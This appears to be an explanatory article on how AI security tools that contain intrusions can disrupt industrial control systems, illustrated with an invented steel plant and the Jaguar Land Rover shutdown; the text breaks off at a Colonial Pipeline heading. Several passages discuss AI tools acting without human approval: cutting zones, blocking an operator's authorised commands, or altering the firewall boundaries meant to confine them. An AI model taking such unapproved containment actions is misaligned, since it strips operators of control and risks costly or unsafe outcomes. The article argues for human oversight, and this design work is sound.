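# Keeping people in control of production lines when AI security tools act on industrial control systems

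## How a production line is controlled and where AI security tools act

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as those in refineries, waterworks, railways and factories. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, including its controllers, operator screens, servers and networks. For a long time these systems were separate from office computers and used their own protocols on special hardware. Low-cost Ethernet, Internet Protocol and wireless devices have since replaced much of that equipment. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that this change makes vulnerabilities and incidents more likely.

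AI security tools use machine learning or a language model to detect intrusions and recommend a response, and some carry out the response without waiting for a person. Containment is an action meant to stop an intrusion from spreading or taking effect, such as isolating a computer or blocking a connection. In an office, containment usually means that someone loses access to files or mail for a while. In a factory, the blocked connection may carry commands that a running machine depends on, so a tool that can contain an intrusion can also affect production. How much it can affect production depends on where it connects to the network and what has to happen between its alarm and its action.

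### A command and its way back

The worked examples from here on use an invented plant that makes steel parts. It has a heat-treatment furnace, a robot machining cell and a packing cell. Each has its own programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and other equipment in a repeating cycle. All three share a server for the human-machine interface (HMI), the screens operators use to see the process and send it commands. They also share an engineering workstation, where engineers change the PLC programs, and a gateway through which machine vendors log in remotely for maintenance. Interrupting a furnace cycle costs the plant 60,000 euros, while cutting off a vendor's session costs 200 euros.

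Suppose the operator of the packing cell wants the conveyor to run at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.4. She enters the new value on her screen, and the HMI server sends it over the plant network to the packing PLC, which stores it as the set point, or target. On its next cycle the PLC reads the belt's actual speed from a sensor and subtracts it from the set point. From the difference, *e*, it computes a new output for the motor. A common formula is proportional-integral-derivative control:

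*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

The output *u* depends on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants to the machine. The motor speeds up, the sensor reading rises and the error shrinks towards zero. Meanwhile, the PLC sends the measured speed back to the HMI server, and the operator sees the number change.

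NIST calls the circuit of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Once it has a set point, the loop between PLC, motor and sensor can run without the screen or the operator. Operators use a slower loop, which passes through the HMI server, to change set points and notice when a machine is malfunctioning. Cutting the connection between the HMI server and the PLC breaks the slower loop but can leave the faster one running.

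The engineering workstation gives deeper access than the HMI because it can load a new PLC program, which can change the rule that turns measurements into outputs. An intruder who controls the workstation can do what an engineer can. Many PLCs have a physical key switch for this reason, and NIST advises plants to leave it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the controller.

Hazardous equipment also has a safety system, separate equipment that brings a process or machine to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. In a safe state the process can do no harm, which for some processes is different from being switched off. The safety systems common in chemical plants and refineries have their own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and they act when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers historically kept them off the control network, although NIST notes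 that some modern designs exchange data with the control system or share a device with it. The invented plant follows the older practice. Its emergency stops and the furnace's over-temperature cut-out run on their own wires, so neither an attacker nor a security tool can trigger or disable them with a network message.

### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers often describe the layout of a plant network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process.

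| Purdue level | Typical contents | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Furnace heaters, robot, conveyor |
| 1 | Controllers | The three PLCs |
| 2 | Supervision of a cell or line | HMI server and screens |
| 3 | Site-wide operations and support | Engineering workstation |
| Between 3 and 4 | Buffer network, or demilitarised zone | Vendor gateway |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Office network |

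NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below.

The IEC 62443 standards for industrial security divide the network differently, into zones and conduits. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes a zone as a group of assets formed on the basis of risk. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. In the invented plant, each production cell is a zone and the shared computers form another. The channels between the HMI server and the furnace PLC belong to one conduit, and the vendors' path from the gateway to the workstation belongs to another. A PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits, according to the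 ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, so an instruction to "isolate the PLC" may mean cutting ten conduits, each with its own effect.

A security tool usually observes the network at one place and acts on it at another. It can observe by copying traffic from a network switch or a passive tap, which leaves the original traffic undisturbed. It can also collect data through software on HMIs, servers and engineering workstations, if this does not slow them down. To act, it must be able to change something, such as a firewall rule, a switch port, a user account or a session at the gateway. NIST asks plants to weigh the effect of automated responses before they install intrusion prevention systems, which block traffic automatically. It suggests placing these systems higher up, for instance at the edge of the buffer network. According to CISA's joint government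 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), other kinds of AI are typically found at particular levels, with predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

Zones also restrict AI itself. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, argues that AI embedded in control software poses little risk to a plant that follows the 62443 standards, because the zone boundary blocks any communication the plant has not explicitly allowed. His argument is good for an assistant that tunes a process or draws screen graphics, but weaker for a security tool with authority over the firewalls, which can change the boundary meant to confine it. Advice from Mike Carr of Xona Systems, a remote-access vendor, fits this case better. He says in the same article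 that plants should keep AI tools from directly accessing production equipment and have a person approve the changes the tools recommend.

### Why a factory network differs from an office network

NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years and OT equipment lasts 10 to 15 years or longer. In *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, Ghanem (2026) gives the example of a controller that has run a packaging line for fifteen years and reboots once a year, during a planned outage. Equipment that old may lack encryption, password protection, error logs and spare memory for security software. A plant can also lose its vendor's support if it installs third-party software without approval. A tool therefore has to protect an old PLC mostly through the network around it.

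Control traffic on that network often has to arrive reliably on time, whereas many office applications can tolerate late or unevenly spaced messages. Ghanem lists ordinary security measures that cause problems here: aggressive scanning can destabilise fragile devices, deep inspection of traffic adds latency, and blocking a suspicious flow may halt production.

Maintenance windows are also rare. Plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and rebooting equipment while a process is running, a standard fix in office IT, is usually unacceptable. In Help Net Security's *Stop fixing OT security with IT thinking*, Ejona Preçi, head of information security at the manufacturer Lindal Group, says that security teams arrange patching dates with vendors well in advance and test updates in a staging environment. When a patch has to wait, they rely on network segmentation, access control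 and monitoring. Known weaknesses can therefore stay open until the next window, which is an argument for tools that respond quickly when someone exploits one.

Factory network traffic is more predictable than office traffic because the same devices exchange the same kinds of message day after day. This makes a factory network easier to guard in one respect, and NIST recommends using the regularity to find anomalies. But Preçi warns that an intruder who enters through a forgotten maintenance account and keeps to normal industrial communication can go unnoticed for a long time. Regular traffic makes a new connection easy to spot but does little to expose an intruder using a familiar one. An engineer who loads a new program onto a PLC and an attacker who does the same may use identical, legitimate software, as Ghanem points out, and only timing, authorisation, sequence and context distinguish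 them.

### From alarm to action and back

Suppose that at 02:40 a vendor's account logs in through the invented plant's gateway, opens a session on the engineering workstation and begins to load a program onto the furnace PLC. The response has six steps.

1. Detect: software flags the unusual hour and a program download for which no maintenance job exists.
2. Judge: a person or a program decides whether this is an attack or a vendor repairing an urgent fault.
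3. Recommend: the options include recording the session, demanding a second proof of identity, ending the session, or cutting the workstation off from the furnace zone.
4. Approve: someone with authority accepts or refuses the recommendation. Alternatively, the case falls under a pre-approved action, a precisely defined response that the plant has authorised in advance for stated conditions.
5. Execute: the gateway, a firewall or software on the workstation carries out the response.
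6. Reverse: the plant restores the connection once the danger has passed or the alarm has proved false.

A tool can take over one of these steps or all of them, and products sold under the same description may differ in which steps they take over. Companies that run a security operations centre, a team that watches alarms around the clock, give the judging step to junior analysts. The analysts close or escalate each alert, and the great majority of alerts are not actionable threats, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

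Reversal is the step that differs most between office and factory. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of how staff in security operations centres view language models in their work, reports that they disagreed about automated response. One participant considered it too risky. Another thought acting late was worse than acting on a mistaken classification, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. This reasoning is sound where undoing the action also undoes most of the harm. It roughly applies to the vendor session in the invented plant, where a mistake costs 200 euros and the vendor logs in again. It does not apply to the furnace, because an administrator can restore a deleted firewall rule in moments, but that does not undo the damage from the interrupted heat treatment, which costs 60,000 euros.

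### Which steps each kind of tool performs

Anomaly detection belongs to the first step. The software learns or is given a description of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the plant departs from it. In *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that most methods examine either network traffic or sensor data, although the two are correlated. They train a graph neural network, a model suited to data about connected things, on both at once and identify anomalies in each. Such a system could link a strange command sent to the furnace PLC with an odd temperature curve a minute later.

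Other detectors need no training. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) compares the process with a digital twin, a software model of it, and looks for violated invariants, which are relations that must hold as long as the equipment works normally. For a furnace, one such relation might be that the temperature cannot fall while the heaters run at full power and the door is shut. A language model explains the alarm only after it has been raised, so the model's errors do not affect detection. A broken sensor can violate an invariant as easily as an attacker can, so a violation alone does not establish the cause.

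A learned response policy works mainly on judging and recommending. Ghanem's system, the clearest recent example for factories, treats defence as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making repeated choices without seeing the true state of things. The software holds a belief *b*ₜ, a set of probabilities over hidden facts such as whether the engineering workstation is compromised. After each action *a*ₜ and each new observation *o*ₜ₊₁ it updates the belief, *b*ₜ₊₁ = τ(*b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁), and a policy π maps the belief to a proposed action. Training in simulation shapes the policy through a reward:

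*r* = *G*_risk + *G*_res − *C*_op − *C*_change − *C*_fp − *P*_safety

The two gains are reduced cyber risk and improved resilience. The cost terms cover disruption to operations (*C*_op), excessive changes and false positives (alarms raised by harmless activity). The last term is a heavy penalty for unsafe actions. In the invented plant, the 60,000 euros would have to be included in *C*_op. If the designers set that figure too low, training could produce a policy that interrupts the furnace far too readily, even if it recognises attacks well.

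Ghanem tested the policy on a simulated manufacturer with three production cells, 74 networked assets and hardwired safety functions. Over 1,000 simulated attacks, the attacker reached the physical process in 24.7 percent under fixed defences, 7.1 percent under simple threshold rules and 3.3 percent under the learned policy. The simulation assumed that the gateway and the workstation supplied reliable data and that attacks resembled the training scenarios, so a real plant should expect weaker results. No strategy could block a critical flow without approval, and the learned policy did better because it reacted earlier to weak signs of credential misuse. In Ghanem's walk-through, its early measures are mild, such as stricter logins for vendors, session recording and closer monitoring. The policy only proposes actions, and a separate layer checks each proposal, obtains approval where the plant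 requires it, and can roll the action back.

Language models can be used at almost any point in the chain. Kong and Youssef (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, gave an off-the-shelf model traffic in Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, and had it label events as normal or critical, with a person reviewing the labels. On two public datasets, it performed about as well as strong conventional detectors without retraining. The model also cited the data behind each label, and tests indicated that this data often influenced its prediction. These citations help a reviewer see what the model relied on, though it can rely on the cited data and still be wrong.

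A language-model agent goes further by choosing its own next steps and using other software to carry them out. The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* start from a single alert, search a live database of security logs for evidence and then close or escalate the alert, much as a junior analyst would. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) also recommends and takes action. It reads system logs, estimates how far recovery has progressed, forms a conjecture about the attacker's tactics and generates several candidate responses. It then predicts the outcome of each response and discards those it expects to lead to a longer recovery. When later alerts differ from its predictions, it revises the conjecture and plans again.

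Its measure, recovery time, suits an office network. In the invented plant, the fastest way to get a clean network might be to cut off the furnace zone at once. A firewall would carry out that command just as it would a command to end a vendor's session. Network traffic doesn't show that ending the session by mistake costs 200 euros, while cutting off the furnace zone by mistake costs 60,000. The plant's engineers have to supply those figures before any tool can take them into account.

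## What control integrity means

Money is only part of what a wrong response can cost a plant. If a security tool cuts the connection between the HMI server and the furnace PLC, the furnace may well finish its cycle without spoiling anything. Until someone restores the connection, though, nobody in the control room can see the furnace temperature or change it. The plant has lost control integrity, which a production process has when all of the following are true:

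- only authorised commands drive the process;
- operators see its true state;
- the people responsible for it can run, change or stop it.

A command here is anything that changes what the equipment does, such as a new set point, a new PLC program or a switch from automatic to manual. A firewall rule is also a command if it stops a machine by blocking a signal the machine needs. A command is authorised when the plant has given the person or program sending it the right to do so in those circumstances. Commands that an intruder sends using a stolen password are not authorised, even though the network accepts the password.

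This is a working definition. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a European draft amendment to the part of IEC 62443 that covers components, lists integrity, availability and essential function among its terms, but not control integrity. Each of these terms covers part of the idea, but a system can keep any one of them while losing control integrity, or lose it while keeping control integrity.

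| Property | What it means | A case where it differs from control integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Nobody has altered data without authority | An intruder with a stolen password sends the furnace a new set point. The message arrives unaltered, but the sender had no authority. |
| Availability | Equipment and services work when people need them | The conveyor runs all night without a fault, at a speed an intruder chose. |
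| Cybersecurity | Systems and data are protected against attack | A thief copies the furnace recipes. Cybersecurity has failed, but operators still see and command the furnace as before. |
| Functional safety | Safety systems work correctly when a dangerous condition arises | An intruder lowers the furnace temperature. The over-temperature cut-out is in perfect order, and the steel comes out too soft. |

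Control integrity can also fail without an attacker. If a worn sensor reports 850 degrees when the furnace is at 880, the operators no longer see the furnace's true state. A mistake by a security tool can also compromise control integrity. The concept is therefore useful for judging such tools, because people can use it to compare harm done by intruders and defenders on the same scale.

### Essential functions and their loss

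The closest established concept to control integrity is the essential function in IEC 62443. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's guide to the standards, *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, defines essential functions as those required to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment under control. They include the safety function, the control function and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment.

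Engineers call it loss of protection when the safety function no longer works. Loss of control means that the control function has failed, for instance because the furnace PLC has crashed and stopped regulating the heaters. Loss of view means that operators can no longer see and manipulate the equipment, although the PLC may still be regulating it. ISAGCA also uses "loss of view" when an operator's screen works but their commands never arrive, which many people would call losing control.

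Clause 4.2 of IEC 62443-3-3, "Support of essential functions", protects these functions. IEC 62443-3-3 is the part of the series that sets requirements for whole control systems. The introduction to the standard, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets the aim that no security measure should be able to disable an essential function or service, and it counts emergency procedures among these. IEC adds that office security measures, as companies often deploy them, do have that potential. ISAGCA's summary of the requirement itself is narrower: security measures must not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports it. So a plant can accept a tool that could blind its operators to the process only if a risk assessment justifies the choice.

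ISAGCA lists three constraints that follow for the design of security measures:

- Access control must not prevent essential functions from operating.
- A denial-of-service event, such as a flood of traffic that overwhelms the network, must not stop safety functions from acting.
- Essential functions must continue when the firewall at the edge of a zone closes completely, which engineers call island mode.

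The invented plant would fail the island-mode test. Its HMI server is outside the furnace zone, so the operators lose their view of the furnace if the firewall around that zone closes. A small operator panel inside the zone would let them see and command the furnace even if a tool closed the firewall.

The rule allows a security action to cause the temporary loss of a non-essential function. IEC expects each plant to identify which functions are essential, and gives engineering support as an example of one that may not be. In the invented plant, a tool could contain a threat by ending a vendor's session or cutting off the engineering workstation without breaking the rule, provided that nobody needs either to keep the process safe and running.

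Much then depends on which functions a plant lists as essential. Rockwell Automation's *Develop Secure High Availability Systems*, a manual for one family of controllers, lists reading inputs, running the user's program, sending outputs, the safety function and high availability. It leaves out the operator's view, which is understandable because a controller has no screen, and Rockwell Automation tells customers to define the essential functions of their own application. But if a plant copied the manufacturer's list, a tool could cut off every operator screen without technically breaking the rule.

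Practitioners also disagree about how common essential functions are. Huehn, a developer of safety-related products, suspects in his blog post *Terminology in IEC 62443* that they are rarer than many people believe and that many components have none, though he is very uncertain. He complains that colleagues mistake a product's main function for an essential function. His doubts concern single components, such as a sensor or a network switch. They matter less to a plant deciding what a security tool may interrupt, because a production line as a whole clearly needs its control function and usually its operators.

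Control integrity also depends on whose commands the controls carry out, which even a complete list of essential functions would leave out. If an intruder logs in as an operator and sends valid set points, every essential function still works. The PLC regulates, the screens show the true temperature and the cut-out is ready.

### How account lockout can break the rule

Account lockout is an ordinary defence that blocks an account after several wrong passwords, so that an attacker cannot keep guessing. MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, recommends it for industrial systems against the misuse of remote access and valid accounts. IEC 62443 also includes lockout among its requirements. The CENELEC draft requires any component that checks logins to be able to limit failed attempts and then deny access for a set time or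 until an administrator unlocks the account.

Suppose the invented plant locks an account for thirty minutes after five failed login attempts. During the night shift, the furnace operator learns that the batch inside is a different grade of steel and needs a lower temperature. Her screen has locked while she was away. In her hurry she mistypes her password five times, and the HMI server locks her out for half an hour. Meanwhile, the PLC works correctly but holds the furnace at the old temperature, which is too high for this steel. She can still press the emergency stop, but that interrupts the cycle and costs the plant 60,000 euros. Nobody has attacked the plant and the lockout has worked as designed, but the operator has lost an essential function.

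An attacker could cause the same loss on purpose by entering wrong passwords for every operator account. CENELEC advises against denying access automatically where operators must respond immediately in an emergency. MITRE similarly tells plants considering lockout to take account of equipment that may affect safety and availability. The CENELEC advice concerns failed logins, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI security tool that suspends the account of an operator whose behaviour looks unusual, since in both cases software removes access when the operator may need it most.

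Plants can still keep lockout for remote logins at the gateway and treat the control room differently. To support critical operations, the draft allows an authorised user to switch off the login requirement in areas with physical access control. Under the draft, login requirements also must not prevent local emergency actions. Huehn's example is the emergency stop, which has to work without requiring a panicked person to type a password.

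### Conflicts between safety and security

Lockout is one example of a wider conflict between security engineers, who often want to deny access when in doubt, and safety engineers, who want the operator to be able to act. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as IEC TR 63069, offers guidance on applying IEC 62443 together with IEC 61508, the main standard for functional safety. It places the safety and security risk assessments within a higher-level risk assessment and includes trade-off analysis among the considerations for assessing risk. It also recommends activities for engineering safety and security together throughout a system's life.

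For the lockout, this would mean comparing the risk of a guessed password with the risk of an operator being unable to reach the furnace controls, and making the decision while designing the system. A plant needs to make the same comparison before it lets an AI tool suspend accounts or close connections. TR 63069 is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than setting requirements as a standard would, and the plant has to weigh the risks itself.

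Safety and security specialists start from different kinds of harm. The summary of the European edition, CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), describes safety as protection from unintentional risks and hazards and security as defence against intentional threats. A mistaken containment involves both, because the harm is unintentional but comes from a measure against an intentional threat. If the safety team examines only equipment faults and the security team examines only attackers, both may overlook it.

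IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or IEC TS 63074, is more specialised. It deals with security threats that can leave a machine's safety-related control system unable to keep the machine operating safely, such as an attack that disables a robot's protective stop. It also outlines how the requirement groups of IEC 62443 may influence such a system. It focuses on intentional malicious actions and leaves out aspects of security that do not affect safety, so it would not cover a batch of soft steel or a packing line that stands idle after a false alarm.

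### Four cases

Some situations are harder to classify than those in the table, and they show where the definition needs interpretation.

Control integrity has failed if a tool cuts off a packing line's screens and operators can no longer see the line's true state or change its speed. This is true even if the line runs normally, with parts still leaving the cell and only authorised commands driving it, because the last set point came from an operator. The emergency stop still works and limits the danger. If the screens go blank, the operator at least knows to go and look at the conveyor, but if they still show the last values received, she may think all is well.

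Suppose instead that a tool detects an attack and brings the robot cell to a safe stop, and no responsible person decided on it at the time. The outcome is safe, but the command may not have been authorised. When the furnace's over-temperature cut-out acts without human approval, nobody thinks the plant has lost control of the furnace, because engineers chose the cut-out's threshold and effect in advance. A stop by the security tool can be authorised in the same way if it is a pre-approved action, the stated conditions have occurred, and the operators can see what happened and restart the cell. If the plant has merely told the tool to "contain threats", control integrity has failed because nobody has decided that this threat justifies this stop, even if a manager reviewing the case the next morning would have done the same.

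In the opposite case, an intruder has reached the engineering workstation but sent no command. Cybersecurity has failed, but control integrity still holds because the process is running on authorised commands and the operators can see and change it. The intruder might load a new program at any moment, which is a good reason to act quickly. But treating control integrity as already lost would obscure the harm a response can do. If the tool cuts the furnace off from its screens, it causes a loss of view that the intruder has not yet caused. Ending the intruder's session removes much of the threat and leaves the operators in control. Control integrity is lost, however, if the intruder has already hidden altered logic in the PLC, even logic that will take effect only next week, because an unauthorised program is then running the furnace.

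In the last case, an operator tries to raise the conveyor speed from 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second, which her job allows, and a tool blocks the command as suspicious. No intruder has sent anything, the screen still shows the correct speed of 0.4, and the line keeps producing. Control integrity has still failed, because the person responsible for the process cannot change it. The failure lasts seconds if the tool shows her the refusal and she can overrule it at once, but if it blocks the command without showing her, she may spend several minutes looking for a fault in the motor.

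A fixed limit is different. If the plant has decided that nobody may run the conveyor faster than 0.6 metres per second, software that refuses a command for 0.8 is enforcing that decision, and the operator never had the authority to send that command.

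## What containment does to a running process

Blocking a single conveyor command may delay an operator by a few seconds. Cutting the furnace off from the network can spoil a batch of steel, though perhaps not for hours. Stopping the furnace PLC would spoil it almost at once. The table lists eight containment actions and how each would affect the invented plant, roughly from least to most disruptive.

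| Action | What it stops | What the process loses | When the effect appears | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log more activity | Nothing, but it preserves evidence | Usually nothing | Never, unless the extra work slows an old device | Switch it off |
| End a remote session | Whoever is using that session | The vendor's help | At once, if a repair is under way | The vendor logs in again |
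| Disable an account | New logins under that name | The work of any person or program that uses it | At once or at the next login | Enable the account |
| Quarantine a file | The file from running or opening | Any software that needs the file | When software next needs it | Restore the file and perhaps restart the software |
| Isolate the engineering workstation | Program changes and malware coming from it | Program repairs and fault diagnosis | When an engineer next needs it | Reconnect it |
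| Block write commands | Changes to set points and programs over the network | Operators' control, though they can still see the process | At the next command or batch | Delete the rule |
| Cut a zone off | All traffic in and out | View, control, new recipes and signals from other cells | After seconds or hours | Delete the rule, then restart whatever has stopped |
| Stop a controller | The program it runs, harmful or not | Automatic control | Within one control cycle | Restart on site, usually with the batch lost |

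This order assumes typical targets. Disabling a vendor's account is mild, but disabling the account that the HMI server uses to log in to the PLCs would leave every operator unable to see the process. Quarantining a file is harmless if it is a stray download, but could stop the HMI screens at the next restart if it belongs to the HMI software. Timing also matters, because isolating the workstation halfway through a program download can leave the PLC without a complete program to run.

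*OT Containment Strategies* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of learning notes created with AI assistance, ranks containment by how much of the network it covers. Level 1 disconnects one computer, level 2 a network segment and level 3 a zone. Level 4 cuts all connections between the office network and OT, and level 5 isolates the OT network completely. The ranking helps a plant match its response to how far an intruder has spread, but it is a poor guide to what the process loses. In the invented plant, disconnecting the HMI server is a level 1 action, yet it takes away the operators' view of all three cells. Cutting off the office network is level 4, but the cells would keep running, with working screens, until they ran out of orders.

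The notes also contain a short decision tree. If the intrusion creates a safety risk, the plant shuts down safely. If there is no safety risk but the attack is spreading, the plant isolates the affected systems immediately. Otherwise, it monitors and plans. Beside the tree, Niedermaier lists the question of whether the plant can isolate a system without upsetting the process, but the tree itself omits it. A tool that followed only the tree would isolate the furnace whenever malware was spreading near it.

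### How a broken connection causes physical harm

Many controllers and motor drives are set up to receive messages from another device at regular intervals. Each message restarts a timer. If the timer runs out, the controller or drive does what its engineers configured for that event, such as keeping the last value, moving to a preset value or stopping. If a message is due every *T* seconds and the controller or drive tolerates *n* missed messages, it reacts after about *n* × *T* seconds.

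Suppose the robot PLC sends the packing PLC a message every half second, and the packing PLC stops the conveyor after three missed messages, about 1.5 seconds after the connection breaks. If a security tool blocks that connection by mistake and unblocks it two seconds later, the conveyor has already stopped, and someone has to check the belt and restart it. A tool can also stop the conveyor without blocking anything, if inspecting the traffic delays the messages long enough.

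Cells also depend on each other through interlocks, which are conditions that must hold before a machine may act. In the invented plant, the robot takes finished parts out of the furnace and puts them on a cooling rack. The furnace PLC opens the door only after the robot PLC has reported over the network that the rack is empty. If a tool cuts this connection, a cautiously designed program leaves the door shut, but one that keeps the last message it received might open the door onto a full rack. Engineers need to know which way their program behaves before anyone cuts the link.

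The loss of recipes and schedules takes longer to affect production. A recipe is the set of temperatures, times and speeds for one product. The HMI server holds the recipes and sends one to the furnace PLC at the start of each batch, so a furnace that loses the server halfway through a batch can finish that batch but cannot start a different product. Schedules often come from higher-level business systems. If a factory loses its schedule, it may have to stop even though every machine works, because staff no longer know what to build.

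Some processes are also dangerous or easily damaged when switched off. A chemical reactor whose contents generate heat needs its stirrer and cooling pump to keep running. An electromagnet carrying steel drops it when the current stops. In a hot furnace, the shaft of the circulation fan can sag if the fan stops turning. In each case the safe state requires something to keep running, and often a controller has to run it. Niedermaier warns against stopping or restarting a suspect PLC before assessing the effect on the process, because even a modified program may be keeping the process safe.

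### Isolating the HMI server

Suppose that at 03:00 the invented plant's furnace is halfway through a four-hour cycle. A tool isolates the HMI server after detecting ransomware there, malicious software that encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

At first all three cells keep running, because the PLCs already hold their set points and exchange interlock signals directly with each other. But the operators have lost their screens and the alarms shown on them. If a part jams on the conveyor, the packing PLC may stop the belt correctly without anyone in the control room noticing.

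The harm then depends on whether anything needs an operator before the screens return. If the three cells together need one every four hours on average, at random times, the chance of at least one such event during an outage of *t* hours is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*t*/4)

The chance that an operator will be needed during an outage is about 8 percent if it lasts 20 minutes and about 39 percent if it lasts two hours. These estimates are rough because the need for an operator is not really random, but they show why a mistaken isolation that ends quickly will often do no harm.

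At 05:00 the furnace finishes and the robot unloads it. The next recipe is on the isolated server, so the furnace stands hot and empty. The robot cell soon runs out of parts, and then the packing cell does. If the ransomware was real, this may still be a good outcome, because isolation may have kept the malware from reaching the engineering workstation and the backup copies of the PLC programs.

Preparation can reduce the loss considerably. Niedermaier advises plants to activate a backup HMI, check that the PLCs are still working correctly, switch on local control panels and follow the process through other sources, such as the historian, a database that records process readings. The invented plant would need these in place beforehand. A historian that gets its readings from the HMI server would stop recording when the tool isolates that server. A printed copy of the next recipe and a panel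 beside the furnace would be enough to start the 05:00 batch.

### Isolating the furnace PLC

Now suppose the HMI server is healthy and the tool flags the furnace PLC as suspect instead. The vendor account that logged in at 02:40 has finished loading its program, and at 03:00 the tool blocks every connection to the PLC. The operators can still see the robot and packing cells but can no longer see or command the furnace.

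If the vendor was making a genuine repair, the batch continues normally until 05:00. The furnace is then ready to unload, but the message that the rack is empty cannot reach it, so the door stays shut and the PLC holds the steel at temperature. If this steel tolerates only an extra half hour, the batch is spoiled at 05:30 and the plant loses 60,000 euros. Pressing the emergency stop would not save the batch, because steel that cools slowly behind a closed door comes out soft.

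With this design, the plant has two and a half hours to discover the mistake without losing any steel. A small change to the PLC program would remove almost all of that time. Engineers might reasonably decide that a furnace nobody can supervise should not keep heating, and program the PLC to switch off the heaters after ten seconds without contact with the HMI server. The same firewall rule would then interrupt the cycle at ten seconds past three. A tool that watches normal network traffic can learn how often the messages arrive, but not what the PLC will do when they stop.

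If the download was an attack, isolating the PLC stops further commands but leaves the attacker's program running. That program then controls the furnace while nobody in the control room can watch, although the hardwired cut-out still prevents overheating. For a suspect PLC, Niedermaier recommends copying its program, comparing the copy with a known good version, watching the physical process closely and preparing a controlled shutdown in case the program proves malicious. Once the tool has cut the network connections, an engineer has to copy the program at the furnace with a laptop.

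A narrower action would often be better for the plant. The firewall could block writes to the furnace PLC while still letting the HMI server read from it, which Niedermaier calls read-only mode. The operators could then still see the temperature and notice if it drifted. However, the robot PLC may deliver its "rack empty" signal by writing a value into the furnace PLC's memory, in which case blocking all writes would keep the door shut, as full isolation would. Blocking writes only from the workstation and the HMI server would let the door keep working.

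### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Real stoppages have been far more expensive than a lost furnace batch. Three of the best known are those at Jaguar Land Rover and Colonial Pipeline, where people decided to shut systems down, and the CrowdStrike outage, where faulty software crashed the computers it was meant to protect. None was caused by an AI tool's containment decision. We can't infer much from this about how often such tools stop production, because a twenty-minute halt after a wrong firewall rule might be recorded only in the plant's own logs. A lack of accidents would also be reassuring only if many plants had already let AI tools cut production connections.

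Goldman, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack*, date the attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to 31 August 2025. Drawing largely on anonymous sources, they report that the attackers had designed their ransomware to encrypt primary and backup servers. JLR shut down its systems within hours, which halted factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, India and China. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025), JLR said it had immediately shut down its systems to limit the damage. Neither account attributes the decision to a security tool.

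The confirmed disruption was in JLR's IT, and it is unclear whether the attackers reached the factories' control systems. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that classifies cyber events by their economic effect, noted that fewer technical details had emerged than usual. It reasoned that JLR probably would not have shut down unless its operational systems were at significant risk, but that serious damage to them was unlikely because JLR began restarting in early October.

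The direct costs were £196 million in the quarter to September, according to JLR (2025). Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack* (2026) put the total at nearly £260 million by December. These figures exclude most of the lost production. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the total cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. In its model, each week of halted production meant close to 5,000 fewer vehicles and a loss of £108 million to JLR's UK manufacturing, or about £540 million over five weeks. Much of the remainder came from suppliers and the slow return to full output.

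That estimate is probably too high in one respect, because in October the centre assumed that full production would return in early January 2026, whereas JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) dates the return to mid-November 2025. Annual profit is an even less reliable measure of the damage. JLR (2026) reported a profit of only £14 million before tax and exceptional items for the year to March, but US tariffs and a weak Chinese market also hurt the company.

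None of these sums measures the cost of the shutdown alone, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. According to Goldman and colleagues, the attackers would have taken complete control of the global network, and the factories might have stood idle for longer. The case does clearly show that a large containment action can be slow to reverse. Switching the systems off took hours, but production began to return only after more than five weeks, because a company has to check and often rebuild its systems before it can safely reconnect them. "Delete the rule" in the table is the last and by far the shortest step of that work.

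The case is also an argument for automatic action. Goldman and colleagues report that the intruders were already inside the network in June 2025. After a hacker published an internal network address that month, JLR updated software and rebuilt an old server used in manufacturing, but too late to keep the intruders out. A tool that recognised them then and ended their sessions might have spared the company a global shutdown in September. But the tool would have had to detect them first, and JLR's staff evidently failed to do so even after a public warning.

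### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

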